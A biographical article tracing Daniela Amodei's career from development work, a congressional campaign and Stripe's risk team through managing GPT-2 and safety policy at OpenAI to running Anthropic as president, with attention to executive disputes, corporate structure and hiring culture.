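# Daniela Amodei's career, from Stripe and OpenAI to president of Anthropic

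## Literature degree, development work, politics and Stripe, 2009 to 2018

Daniela Amodei (born 1987) is an American executive and co-founder of the artificial intelligence (AI) company Anthropic. She is its president and board chair, as International Business Times' *Who Is Daniela Amodei?* (2026) reported when the company listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model, which is an AI system that learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing and can then write, answer questions and carry out tasks. Amodei and six colleagues started the company in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. She had joined OpenAI in 2018 and became its vice president of safety and policy. AI safety work aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or the pursuit of goals that nobody intended.

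Amodei uses the term "AI safety" broadly. In an interview at Stanford's business school that McDowell (2026) published, she described it as "radical responsibility" for the technology a company develops, and said it covers child safety and users' wellbeing as well as biological weapons and cyberattacks. She added that Anthropic had not invented this work and had learned from safety and security teams at older technology companies. Her longest job before AI, at the payments company Stripe, ended in roughly this kind of work. Little else in her career before 2018 points towards AI. She calls herself a generalist, and joked to the same audience that anyone reading her CV would wonder what she was good at.

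### Santa Cruz, Maryland and Uganda

Amodei grew up in San Francisco and attended the University of California, Santa Cruz, on a scholarship for classical flute, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic* (Cox, 2026). She graduated in 2009 with a BA in English literature. International Business Times reports that the scholarship was partial and that she graduated summa cum laude. The speaker biography in Stanford University's *Daniela Amodei @ Entrepreneurial Thought Leader Speaker Series (ETL)* (2024) omits the honour and lists her degree as English literature, politics and music. Politics and music were probably further subjects within one degree. Amodei calls her degree simply "literature", and told the Stanford audience that she would choose it again.

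It was a bad year to look for work. She remembered thinking that she had "a literature degree and no skills", and she wanted to make access to food, water and medicine fairer. Some of this interest came from conversations at home. Her older brother Dario, then a doctoral student at Princeton, would stay up late with her on his visits, discussing technology, charity and how to improve the world, according to 凤凰网's *从拒绝马斯克到掌管Anthropic，这对兄妹的故事比AI更离奇* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal profile. They often discussed effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and that later funded much AI safety work.

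The fullest list of her early employers is The Org's *Daniela Amodei*, a profile on a website of company organisation charts. It reads like a CV and probably derives from hers, so its figures are best treated as her own claims. The list begins in 2010 with a business development post at the IRIS Center, a development research and advisory centre at the University of Maryland, College Park. At a centre that depends on grants and contracts, business development usually means finding funders and helping to write bids. In 2011 she became a fellow at Conservation Through Public Health, which ThePrint describes as a Uganda-based organisation that helps people and wildlife live alongside each other. Diseases pass between people and the animals near them, so running a clinic can also help conservation.

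According to The Org, she worked there with the chief executive on a "strategic grant-making plan" and gave senior staff "development training". Small charities like this one mostly receive grants, and "development" in the charity world commonly means fundraising, so both of her development jobs may have been largely about raising money. The phrase "worked in global health" in shorter profiles suggests a rather different kind of work. The Org doesn't mention any grants won or money raised.

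凤凰网 also reports that she went to Uganda for a five-month project, but doesn't name an employer. This was very likely the 2011 fellowship, since the country matches and five months is a plausible length for a fellowship.

### The Cartwright campaign and office

Amodei left development work because she felt she was not having enough effect. As she put it at Stanford, "I need some skills." She gained them in north-eastern Pennsylvania, working on the 2012 US House campaign of Matt Cartwright, a trial lawyer who beat a sitting congressman, Tim Holden, in the Democratic primary.

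The Org lists Amodei as both deputy field director and field director of the campaign, without indicating which came first, though she was probably promoted from deputy. A campaign's field staff handle direct contact with voters. They recruit volunteers, draw up lists of people to call or visit, run the phone banks and record the answers, so that in the last days the campaign can focus on supporters who might not otherwise vote. Amodei reports recruiting more than 80 volunteers and personally making 11,000 calls to voters. Over six months of six-day weeks, that is about 70 calls a day, which is demanding but feasible because most such calls go unanswered and end within seconds. Nobody outside the campaign appears to have checked either number, and it is unknown how many votes the calls changed.

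Cartwright won in November and took Amodei to Washington. When he filled his office, PoliticsPA, a news site on Pennsylvania politics, published a staff list that named her as scheduler, the person who keeps the member's calendar. Some biographies say instead that she managed Cartwright's communications, but PoliticsPA listed Shane Seaver, who had run the campaign from the start, as communications director. The Org describes her role as "Scheduling and Communications", which may explain the confusion, since junior staff in a small office often do some of both. The PoliticsPA list deserves more weight because it was published at the time, while the profiles appeared a decade later.

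She stayed less than a year. She has said that politics taught her that a few young people who work very hard can change things. She also noticed that a start-up offered the same feeling with more money and shorter hours than a campaign, which took 80 hours a week.

### Recruiting engineers at Stripe

Stripe sells software that lets businesses take card payments online. The brothers Patrick and John Collison founded it. In the interview that McDowell published, Amodei recalled that the company had about 40 people when she arrived in 2013. Her friends on Capitol Hill could not see why anyone would leave Congress for a payments company.

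Amodei joined Stripe as a technical recruiter, finding and hiring engineers. A technical recruiter first works with the head of a team to turn "we need someone for the database" into a description of what the person must be able to do in the first year. The recruiter then looks for candidates, mostly among people who already have good jobs and have never heard of the company. After that, the recruiter arranges interviews, makes sure the interviewers test different things, collects their judgements, pushes for a decision and tries to get the candidate to accept. The job doesn't require writing code, but it does require understanding enough engineering to notice when two managers use the same word for different jobs. Stripe had 40 people, so each hire was a noticeable share of the staff.

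Cloudwars, a trade publication, describes her as a leading member of the recruiting team who developed the technical hiring strategy with the chief technology officer, the vice president of engineering and the team leads. Her Stanford biography says she managed recruiting. The two descriptions may both be accurate, but for different years. Neither source gives the number of engineers she hired, so the best evidence that Stripe valued her work is the indirect evidence that the company kept her and gave her a quite different job. The recruiting job also brought her into contact with Greg Brockman, then Stripe's chief technology officer and later a co-founder of OpenAI.

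Amodei has said more about what she learned at Stripe than about her work there. In Stanford eCorner's *‘Helpful, Honest, Harmless’ AI [Entire Talk]* (2024), she called watching the Collison brothers run Stripe "great training wheels" for working with her own brother. Claire Hughes Johnson, a senior Stripe executive who later wrote the management book *Scaling People*, gave her the idea that people who know their own working habits, and what irritates them, will seek out the right partners. Amodei has also said that years among Stripe's engineers left her unafraid of technical talk, which is plausible because she had spent her days asking engineers what they needed.

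### Risk, user policy and underwriting

Cloudwars reports that she left recruiting in 2015 to become a risk program manager, then took on user policy and underwriting as a risk manager in 2016. The Org lists all these titles under a single period starting in 2013, which cannot be right if she began as a recruiter.

Risk work at a payments company means deciding which merchants to accept, which kinds of business to prohibit and how to limit losses from fraud. When a customer buys something by card, the payments company passes the money to the merchant within days, but the customer can dispute the charge for months afterwards if the goods never came or a thief used the card. The customer's bank then takes the money back, and the payments company has to recover it from the merchant. If the merchant has gone bankrupt or never existed, the payments company bears the loss, so accepting a new merchant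 carries a risk similar to that of making a small loan.

The work goes in stages:

1. User policy comes first. The company writes down which businesses it will not serve, following the law, the rules of the card networks and the demands of its partner banks. In those years a cannabis shop with a state licence would have failed at this point however healthy its finances, because federal law still prohibited the trade.
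2. Next the company checks that the applicant is who they claim to be and sells what they claim to sell. A common fraud is to open a sham shop, charge stolen cards through it and disappear with the payout.
3. Underwriting follows, a term that comes from insurance. An analyst estimates how much money the company could lose on this merchant, and how likely that is.
4. The analyst then sets terms. Between yes and no there are limits on volume, slower payouts and reserves, meaning a share of the takings that the company holds back for a time.
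5. After acceptance the company watches for warning signs such as a jump in sales or a run of disputes, and tightens or loosens the terms as the merchant builds up a record.

Suppose a new firm wants to sell tickets from January for a music festival in July, and expects to take $200,000 a month. The business is legal and the founders are real people, so it passes the first two stages. But by the end of June it will have collected $1.2 million for a festival that has not happened. If the payments company keeps half a per cent of sales after paying the banks and card networks, it stands to earn $6,000. It would lose $1.2 million if the festival collapsed, the money was gone and every ticket-holder disputed the charge. The account therefore loses money on average if the chance of collapse exceeds one in 200, and first-time festivals are surely riskier than that.

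Refusing would be simple, but it would turn away many honest organisers. A reserve of 30 per cent does little, since the possible loss is still $840,000 and the break-even chance only moves to one in 140. Holding back 90 per cent brings it to one in 20, but the organiser needs the ticket money to pay deposits to the bands, so withholding it makes the collapse more likely. A sensible analyst would look for other reassurance, such as accounts from an earlier event, cancellation insurance, or an agreement to release the money in parts as the organiser books the site and the performers. Somebody also has to write the decision up as a rule, because a different analyst will have forty more festivals to assess next week.

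Amodei managed that last task, turning single judgements into policy that a team can apply. By The Org's figures, which are again probably her own, she led three teams with 26 people. Twelve reported to her directly, and some of them managed the other 14. The same profile lists an average employee satisfaction rating of 94 per cent, without details of who ran the survey or how many people answered. The rating fits what she told the eCorner audience, that the people who report to her describe a supportive manager with high standards, but both claims come from her side, so neither confirms the other. A risk manager's results would normally show in fraud losses, the share of payments that customers dispute and the number of good merchants the company wrongly turns away. The Org's profile includes none of these figures, so it shows the size of her job but not how well she did it.

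Fortune's *Daniela Amodei* sums up this stage of her career as "trust and safety", the usual name at internet companies for the staff who deal with fraud and abuse. The label is fair, and it makes her later move to an AI company look less odd than her literature degree does. In both fields, people have to anticipate how a product will be misused and decide what to allow before they have the evidence. But a payments company sees thousands of merchants fail and can count its losses from each one, so its analysts learn within a few months whether their rules were too loose. There is no such record of past cases for the gravest harms that people fear from AI.

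Amodei has said she spent "almost six years" at Stripe. The dates suggest it was closer to five, since she was still working for Cartwright in early 2013 and joined OpenAI in 2018 at Brockman's invitation.

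## Managing people, technical teams and safety policy at OpenAI, 2018 to 2020

Greg Brockman, a friend and former colleague, recruited Amodei to OpenAI. He often visited the San Francisco house she shared with her brother Dario and Holden Karnofsky, who ran a large effective altruist foundation. Brockman gave a speech when she married Karnofsky in 2017, according to *毛绒玩具当“顾问”？*, 李's Chinese summary of Kevin Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles*. Dario had turned down a place on OpenAI's founding team in 2015 but joined in mid-2016. The siblings had never worked at the same company before Daniela joined him there.

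In 2018, OpenAI was a non-profit research laboratory with nothing to sell. In a charter published that April, it committed to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would benefit everyone. It promised to stop competing with any careful rival that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. It also expected to publish less of its research as safety concerns grew.

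When Amodei joined OpenAI at Brockman's invitation, its leadership was already divided. Keach Hagey described the conflict in an investigation for the Wall Street Journal, which To Vima republished in 2026. In 2017 Elon Musk, then the main funder, had Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, list what each employee had contributed. Between 10 and 20 per cent of the 60 staff then lost their jobs, which Amodei's brother Dario thought needlessly cruel. Musk left in early 2018, and Sam Altman, another co-founder, took the lead. Dario agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He later learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire him if he did a bad job.

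Her marriage to Karnofsky was a further complication. He had sat on OpenAI's board since 2017, when his foundation, Open Philanthropy, granted OpenAI $30 million. The foundation disclosed at the time that he lived with Dario and was engaged to Daniela. Once she took the job, Karnofsky was overseeing an organisation in which his wife and brother-in-law were both managers.

### Her posts and their dates

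Fortune lists her posts as engineering manager and vice president of people, then senior vice president of safety and policy. It's unclear whether she held the first two at the same time or one after the other. Hagey calls her a "jill-of-all-trades" who worked on engineering management and recruiting, which suggests that the first two posts overlapped. 李 writes that she moved into technical management some time after she arrived, so she may have begun with recruiting, which she knew from Stripe.

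A vice president of people handles hiring, pay, performance reviews and complaints across the whole organisation, while an engineering manager is responsible for the work of particular teams. One person can do both jobs in a small laboratory, but an engineer with a complaint about their manager would then have to take it to that same manager.

Fortune probably erred in calling Amodei a senior vice president in her last role at OpenAI. Other biographies call her vice president of safety and policy. When OpenAI announced her brother Dario's departure, it called him vice president of research, and in the same notice it made Mira Murati a senior vice president. If Fortune were right, Amodei would have outranked Dario, who was helping to set the laboratory's research direction.

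Two Fortune profiles date Daniela Amodei's departure from OpenAI to 2021. She and her colleagues left in December 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Fortune probably merged the two events. She therefore spent less than three years at OpenAI and was in charge of safety and policy only for the last part of that time.

### Managing the GPT-2 team

The main episode of her first two years was GPT-2, a large language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and OpenAI trained it on the text of eight million web pages. In the best-known example, a researcher typed two sentences about scientists finding a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued them as a fluent news story with an invented expert. Although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word, it could also summarise, translate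 and answer questions, but rather badly.

The researcher Alec Radford had laid the groundwork with the first GPT model in 2018. According to Hagey, Amodei led the language project jointly with him. She had no research background, so the scientific choices, such as what data to use and which experiments to run, must have rested largely with Radford and his colleagues. A manager without research training has to trust the researchers on whether an idea is good, but she can still do other work the project needs, such as deciding who joins the team, arguing for its share of the laboratory's computers, noticing when someone is stuck or two people are solving the same problem, and settling when to stop experimenting and write up the results.

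The executives fought over one staffing decision. Brockman wanted to work on the language project, but Dario, then research director, wanted to keep him out. Amodei told Brockman that he could not join. Altman pressed her to find a compromise, but she said she would sooner give up leading the project than take Brockman, and Altman asked her to stay. Dario then gave a staff meeting a list of reasons for excluding Brockman, including that Radford did not want to work with him, which mortified Radford. Altman and Brockman reluctantly agreed to the exclusion.

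A team's leaders often have a say over who joins it, and if Radford did object, Amodei had a good reason to refuse. But the person she was turning away was a founder of OpenAI who had also hired her, and her brother had already taken a side in the dispute. Colleagues could not easily have told whether she was protecting her team or the influence she and her brother held.

### The staged release

OpenAI did not publish the full GPT-2 model in February. Its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, cited the risk that people would use the model to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. A laboratory cannot recall a model's parameters after publishing them, because anyone can copy them. OpenAI therefore published a small version first, watched what people did with it, and released larger versions over the year.

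| Date in 2019 | Largest version public | What OpenAI did alongside |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Described the full model but withheld it |
| May | 355 million | Began sharing larger versions with selected researchers |
| 20 August | 774 million | Published a six-month review and a model agreement for sharing with other institutions |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published the full model and a final report |

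(OpenAI at first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million, because of a counting error.)

Many researchers disliked the policy. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip company Nvidia, objected that AI had advanced through open sharing and that OpenAI was doing the opposite while claiming the moral high ground. Others suspected a publicity stunt. The delay could also work only if nobody else built a similar model. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. This made a model of that size available to spammers more than two months before OpenAI released its own.

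In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This gives the policy only limited support, because a harmless model would have produced the same result without any precautions. The delay did allow time for some research. Partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, and the average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. On this measure, the 774-million version released in August had already brought most of the gain, which made releasing the full model easier to defend. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time, though it did not think this accurate enough to use alone.

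Amodei is listed as an author of the February announcement, along with Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Dario, Jack Clark, Miles Brundage and Sutskever. She is not listed on the technical paper about the model, which fits her role as a manager who did not run the experiments. The announcement explained and defended OpenAI's decision to hold the model back, so she publicly put her name to that decision. Her authorship doesn't show who first proposed a staged release, whether she had doubts, or who made the final decision.

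The later stages seem to have been mostly other people's work. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the November report, lists Clark and Brundage, who both worked on policy, as authors, but not Amodei. Going by the order in which Fortune gives her posts, she took over safety and policy only after her time as an engineering manager, so her last title is no reason to credit her with designing the release policy in February 2019. The safest description is that she managed the team that built GPT-2 and publicly supported OpenAI's cautious release of it.

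### Quarrels over authority

OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft in July. When it introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in 2020, it kept the model on its own computers and let approved customers use it over the internet. Deciding which customers to approve was much more like Amodei's risk work at Stripe than any of the work on GPT-2 had been.

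It also caused arguments. In *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, 龙 summarises Roose's account that Dario asked Altman for the list of customers in the private trial and later found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned. Altman also proposed giving the rapper Kanye West early access, but Clark, who ran policy, stopped it. Daniela Amodei's part in these decisions is unknown.

龙 reports that Amodei's clashes with management increased as she took over more technical teams. 李 names Brockman and Murati among the executives she disagreed with, but doesn't say what the dispute with Murati was about. It may have been about how quickly to release things, since Murati led the launch of GPT-3 as a product, but this is a guess.

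To think through such conflicts, Amodei and Karnofsky gave management personalities to their stuffed animals and asked how each would handle a problem at work. Jinji, a lazy cat, favoured skipping meetings. Maura, a pink bear, was demanding and careful about detail, and Beary Bonds, a panda, argued for generosity. Almost nobody at OpenAI knew about the exercise, which Amodei told Roose in 2023 had been very useful for analysing personality types.

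It did not stop her relations with Altman and Brockman from collapsing. According to Hagey, a few months after November 2019 Altman called the siblings into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. When he said that another senior executive had told him, Amodei fetched the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the siblings began shouting at him. Karnofsky, who was on the board, would have been sympathetic to such a campaign, which may help explain why Altman took the rumour seriously but is not evidence that the campaign existed.

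By March 2020 the executives were getting on so badly that Altman asked them to write reviews of one another. In a long review of Amodei, Brockman accused her of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. Altman read it beforehand and called it "tough but fair". Amodei answered it point by point, and the argument became so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review.

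It's hard to judge Brockman's complaint without knowing which processes he meant. Much of a safety manager's job is adding steps, such as a test before a launch or a second signature before a risky customer gets access. The same step can be a sensible check or a way of blocking a rival, depending on whether Daniela Amodei would have applied it equally to a project she liked. Her earlier refusal to let Brockman join the language project would have made him expect to be blocked.

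### The Pandas

Dario's allies at OpenAI became known as "the pandas", after his favourite animal. 凤凰网 mentions the nickname in its summary of *They Run Anthropic. They Want to Keep It Weird*, a profile of the siblings by Jin, Zeff and Hagey (2026), and attributes the group's break with Brockman to disagreements over management authority and AI safety.

In practice the two subjects were hard to separate. 龙 describes both siblings building an inner circle in 2020, with private Slack channels. Former colleagues complained that Dario would settle arguments by declaring his position morally right on safety grounds. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a profile in The Information, adds that he made much of his team's code private while OpenAI still encouraged staff to share their research. He wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed them out on paper.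 Before GPT-3's training began, his team also worried that the model might turn out to be AGI, and this worry delayed Microsoft's investment by months.

GPT-3 was nowhere near AGI, so the fear was wrong on that point. The secrecy made some sense to anyone who shared the fear, since a dangerous result is safer when fewer people know it. But colleagues outside the group had to take Dario's word for a danger they were not allowed to see. This put Amodei in an awkward position, because as head of safety and policy she needed the trust of the whole organisation, and many of her colleagues evidently saw her as belonging to one side.

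### Negotiating "the Divorce"

Dario had thought about leaving in 2019, possibly for DeepMind, a rival lab. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who worked with him, suggested instead that the people most concerned with safety leave together and start a company. Before they did, Dario gave Altman his conditions for staying. 龙 reports that they included a veto for the safety team over new products, which he expected Altman to refuse. In Hagey's version, Altman came to Dario's house to ask him to stay, and Dario said he would need to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. He may well have made all three demands. Each would have taken power from Altman or Brockman, and the veto would also have given the safety staff a lasting way to stop a release.

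The seven who planned to leave had a secret Slack channel called "BATNA", a term from negotiation courses that stands for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", meaning what you will do if the talks fail. They planned theirs by discussing which researchers to take, where to find money and how many processors they would need, according to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026). When Altman would not meet Dario's conditions, they hired lawyers to settle the terms of what they called "the Divorce".

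Amodei led these negotiations, as both Hagey and 李 report. 龙 gives the main terms:

- The leavers had a few weeks to recruit the OpenAI staff they wanted, and then promised not to recruit any more for a year.
- They could take some internal research documents with them.
- Each side promised not to disparage the other in public.

The first term was probably the most valuable for a company with no computers, data or product. Seven people announced their departure in December, and Hagey says the siblings and "nearly a dozen other employees" left within weeks, so the recruiting period may have brought in about half a dozen more. OpenAI got a year's protection from further losses. It's impossible to say how much of this was Amodei's doing and how much the lawyers', but her colleagues trusted her with the part of the plan where a mistake would have hurt them most.

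Dario announced the departures at an online staff meeting that December. Clark typed "I love you all" into the chat. OpenAI then removed all seven from the call, closed their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops remotely. This was abrupt, but many companies cut off staff who are leaving to compete with them.

### How each side explained the break

In a friendly public announcement on 29 December 2020, OpenAI thanked Dario, said that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project with less product development and more research, and said it looked forward to working with them. It did not name Amodei, although she was a vice president. The siblings were equally polite when they explained the move on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in March 2022. They presented it as a positive choice by a small group who shared one view of AI research and safety and wanted to concentrate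 on it together.

By then both sides had promised not to criticise each other, so their politeness is little evidence of why the group left. The accounts from 2026 are much harsher. Roose reports that Dario considered Altman a two-faced manipulator and Brockman power-hungry and reckless, and resented the decision to commercialise OpenAI. Some at OpenAI privately called the siblings power-hungry and hypocritical.

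The accounts conflict most directly over commerce. OpenAI's announcement implied a split between product and research, and Roose's version partly supports this. Dario denied in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had left over the Microsoft deal or commercialisation, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. His memo from his last weeks at OpenAI fits this fairly well, since he proposed in it an ideal company that would be 75 per cent devoted to the public good and 25 per cent to the market. He more likely objected to the terms of the deals and to the people making them. During the Microsoft talks, for instance, he had fought to protect the charter's promise to help a safer rival, and came to believe that Altman had given way and lied to him about it.

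The two sides also disagree about a fundraising idea from 2017, before Amodei arrived. Five people told Roose about a plan to auction rights to future AGI among governments. Dario criticised the plan in an email that December, saying it was likely to worsen an arms race. An OpenAI spokesperson said the organisation had briefly considered becoming an international project but had "never" considered selling AGI to any country. The email strongly suggests that people discussed something like a sale, though a discussion among a few executives would not amount to a decision by OpenAI.

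Brockman has a different explanation. One evening in 2016, at the shared house, he argued that AI's makers should tell the whole American public what was coming. Dario and Karnofsky doubted that it was wise to broadcast the boldest predictions, and Dario preferred to tell the government first. Brockman came to see that evening as an early sign of how OpenAI's and Anthropic's philosophies differed.

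Amodei's reasons for leaving OpenAI are harder to establish than her brother's, because the surviving memos and emails about safety are mostly his. The known disputes that drove her out were mostly about management, such as who could join a team, what she had told the board, and whether she used procedure to get her way. Her later work suggests that she cared just as much about the danger of the technology.

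## Founding Anthropic and running it as president, 2021 to 2026

Seven of the people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. They were Daniela and Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah (Caproasia, 2026). Other colleagues followed within weeks, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its initial public offering (IPO), lists only these seven as co-founders.

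Several of them had known each other long before OpenAI. In the Stanford interview that McDowell published, Amodei said that she had known Kaplan and Olah for about 15 years, that Brown and McCandlish had been roommates, and that Kaplan and McCandlish had worked together at Stanford. She and Dario had also managed all five of the others at OpenAI, and she thought most had reported to both siblings. She sees this as an advantage because the founders already knew how to give one another feedback. It probably also prevented an early argument about who was in charge. She advised students choosing a co-founder to go on holiday together first and share a room.

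Dario became chief executive and Daniela became president. Cox lists Kaplan as chief science officer, McCandlish as chief architect, Brown as head of computing, Clark as head of policy and Olah as leader of research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Cox dates these titles to the founding, though McCandlish was chief technology officer until 2025. All seven founders hold about the same number of shares, which is unusual because a founding chief executive often keeps more than the others.

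Amodei was the only career manager among the founders. Before the company existed, her first task for Anthropic was to negotiate the group's departure from OpenAI. In a podcast interview with the investment firm Sixth Street (2026), she said the early staff included political scientists, ethicists and biologists. She also says the founders took a while to choose a legal form for the company.

### A public benefit corporation

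Anthropic's founders expected to run a business from the beginning, unlike OpenAI's. Amodei explained at Stanford that they thought AI would create a lot of economic value, and that they wanted a structure that also expressed their commitment to safety. A charity cannot sell shares, and training large models takes computing power that a company has to order far in advance. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026. Donors would probably not have given even a tenth of that.

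The founders set up Anthropic as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must run it for the benefit of its shareholders, at least in the long run. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects and with a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

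In 2026 Anthropic held back the general release of its Mythos class of models, which were very good at finding flaws in software. Customers would want the models, but so would criminals, and a few months' delay could give other firms time to repair their systems. Anthropic's directors can treat harm to others, such as a hacked hospital, as a reason in itself for such a delay. Directors of an ordinary company could have made the same decision, but they would have had to argue that it served shareholders in the end, perhaps by avoiding lawsuits.

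The legal duty is fairly weak, though. The law requires directors to weigh these interests but doesn't specify how much weight each should get, so a board that released the model at once could also claim to have balanced them. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so the hospital cannot. This corporate form mostly permits directors to put safety ahead of profit, and whether they do depends a good deal on who they are and who can replace them.

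### The division of work with Dario

By 2026 Dario managed only his chief of staff, Avital Balwit, and every other senior leader reported to his sister, Daniela, according to a Bloomberg interview cited in *Dario Amodei only has 1 direct report, his chief of staff* (Fore, 2026). Dario called the arrangement "incredibly freeing".

凤凰网's *万亿AI巨头的罕见运营模式* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report, adds that Amodei runs most daily operations and reports to the board. Executives under her include Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, who joined in 2024, and Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, who joined in 2025. She therefore oversees finance, sales and most of the staff. If Fore's "every other senior leader" is literally true, she also oversees the co-founders who run research and computing.

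Dario still sets the general direction of research and company strategy, and writes the long public essays. He also handles some crises himself. As an example of the work that still fell to him, he cited the early 2026 negotiation with the Pentagon over AI safety.

It's unclear how long they have worked this way. Fore writes that Dario has managed one person "all this time", but the Chinese summary says the executives switched to reporting to Amodei and that the company is trying out the arrangement. A gradual change would fit both accounts. Amodei said at Stanford that many of the people she works with had reported to her for three or four years, so she must have had a large share of the management by about 2023.

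For comparison, the average chief executive has about ten direct reports, Sam Altman about six and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia about 60. Eric Lee, a management professor whom Fore consulted, suggested that Anthropic can "get away with just one" because its top team is less complex than Nvidia's. This explanation seems to overlook that Anthropic has the usual set of executives, and somebody has to settle their disputes, review their work and decide whose budget grows. Most chief executives do this for their own teams, but at Anthropic Amodei does it instead of her brother, the chief executive.

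Amodei describes her work with researchers as knowing "my lane, and their lane". She told the Stanford audience that she certainly couldn't have trained GPT-2 or GPT-3, but contributed things that the researchers did less well. She uses Claude to help prepare performance reviews, giving it several years of notes on the same person to identify recurring problems. She also gives it her staff's feedback on her, and its suggestions have sometimes included extra coaching.

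The arrangement depends heavily on trust between Amodei and her brother, the chief executive. She says they have been fighting and getting over it for almost 40 years. Their closeness is less obviously good for everyone else. An Anthropic executive who thinks she is wrong can go to him or to the board, which she chairs, whereas a manager at OpenAI who fell out with one of the siblings could go to Altman.

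### Hiring and culture

Amodei's work on company culture is the easiest to follow, although she shares it with her brother, Dario. In February 2026 he said he spent a third of his time on culture, maybe 40 per cent (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and by June he put it at about half. Both siblings treat it as perhaps their first priority, largely because the company has grown so fast.

| Date | Employees |
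|---|---|
| December 2023 | about 300 |
| November 2025 | over 2,000 |
| End of 2025 | 2,300 |
| May 2026 | about 3,000 |
| September 2026 | about 5,300 |

The early figures come from Pasricha, the year-end figure from Fore and the May figure from The Information. By these figures, the company doubled about every eight months, and between May and September 2026 it added as many people as it had employed at the start of the year. More than half the staff in September had been there less than nine months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reported a similar estimate from the investor Paul Kedrosky, who put median tenure at about nine months.

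New employees at a small company learn its habits by watching colleagues who have been there for years. At Anthropic in 2026, a new employee's nearest colleague may well have joined only the previous spring. Amodei has responded by putting some of this knowledge into procedures.

One of them is a values interview, which candidates take in addition to skills tests. Interviews of this kind usually ask about past conduct, such as a time when the candidate disagreed with an employer or gave up something for a principle. The difficulty is the number of interviews. Anthropic added about 3,000 people in the first nine months of 2026. If three finalists had a values interview for each post, that would be 9,000 interviews, or about 230 a week. Amodei can sit in on only a few, so she has to rely on other interviewers. If each did two a week, she would need more than a hundred, many of them recent arrivals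 themselves. They need to agree on what a good answer is, or they end up judging how likeable the candidate is.

Amodei had faced this problem in her risk work at Stripe, where fraud losses showed whether the rules worked. A bad values interview is much harder to detect, because the company never learns what became of the people it rejected, and candidates who have read about the interview can rehearse for it.

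The "Working With Me" guides are for use after someone joins. In each one, a person writes down how they like to work, including when to message or call them, how they take bad news, and what irritates them. The idea is similar to what Amodei says she learned from Claire Hughes Johnson at Stripe. A guide can save a new team some weeks of guessing, but it relies on people describing themselves accurately, and managers may leave out faults such as a bad temper.

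Anthropic has also held a gathering called "Keep Anthropic weird", a phrase that Jin and colleagues echoed in the title of their profile of the siblings. The name probably borrows from "Keep Austin Weird", a slogan people in Austin, Texas, used to support local shops against chains. The worry at Anthropic is similar, because a company that grows this fast has to hire from large technology companies, and the new employees bring those companies' habits with them.

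### What the attrition figure measures

The best figure in support of all this work is the 1 per cent "regrettable attrition" that Anthropic reports in its IPO filing. The term normally means the share of staff who resign when the company wanted to keep them, so it excludes dismissals and resignations the company welcomed. One per cent of the September workforce would be 53 people, which is very few for an industry whose companies constantly hire one another's staff.

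Anthropic decides which departures count as regrettable. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a public attack on the safety practices of Anthropic and OpenAI, but his departure would have counted as regrettable only if Anthropic classed it as a loss.

Fast growth also lowers the rate. People seldom leave a job in their first months, and in September 2026 fewer than four in ten of Anthropic's staff can have been there a full year. If nobody left during the first year and 10 per cent left in each year after that, the rate for the whole company would be under 4 per cent, even if its culture had no effect. Growth of this kind explains much of the gap between an ordinary rate and 1 per cent, but not all of it.

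Money may also have kept employees at Anthropic. Staff costs had passed $100,000 per person per month by November, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). Technology companies commonly make new employees wait a year for their first shares. If Anthropic does the same, more than half of its staff would have lost all their shares by leaving in September, two months before trading began. Palazzolo published *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day of the listing. The attrition rate for 2027, when many employees will be rich enough to leave, should be a much better test of Amodei's methods.

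All seven founders were still at the company in 2026, which the siblings have cited as a sign of its culture. This is perhaps better evidence, but the founders were old friends and colleagues who chose one another, so we can't infer much from their staying about how well the company absorbs new employees once it has thousands.

### President, board chair and one of seven

The S-1 of 26 October 2026 lists Amodei as president, chairperson of the board and a member of the Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven co-founders.

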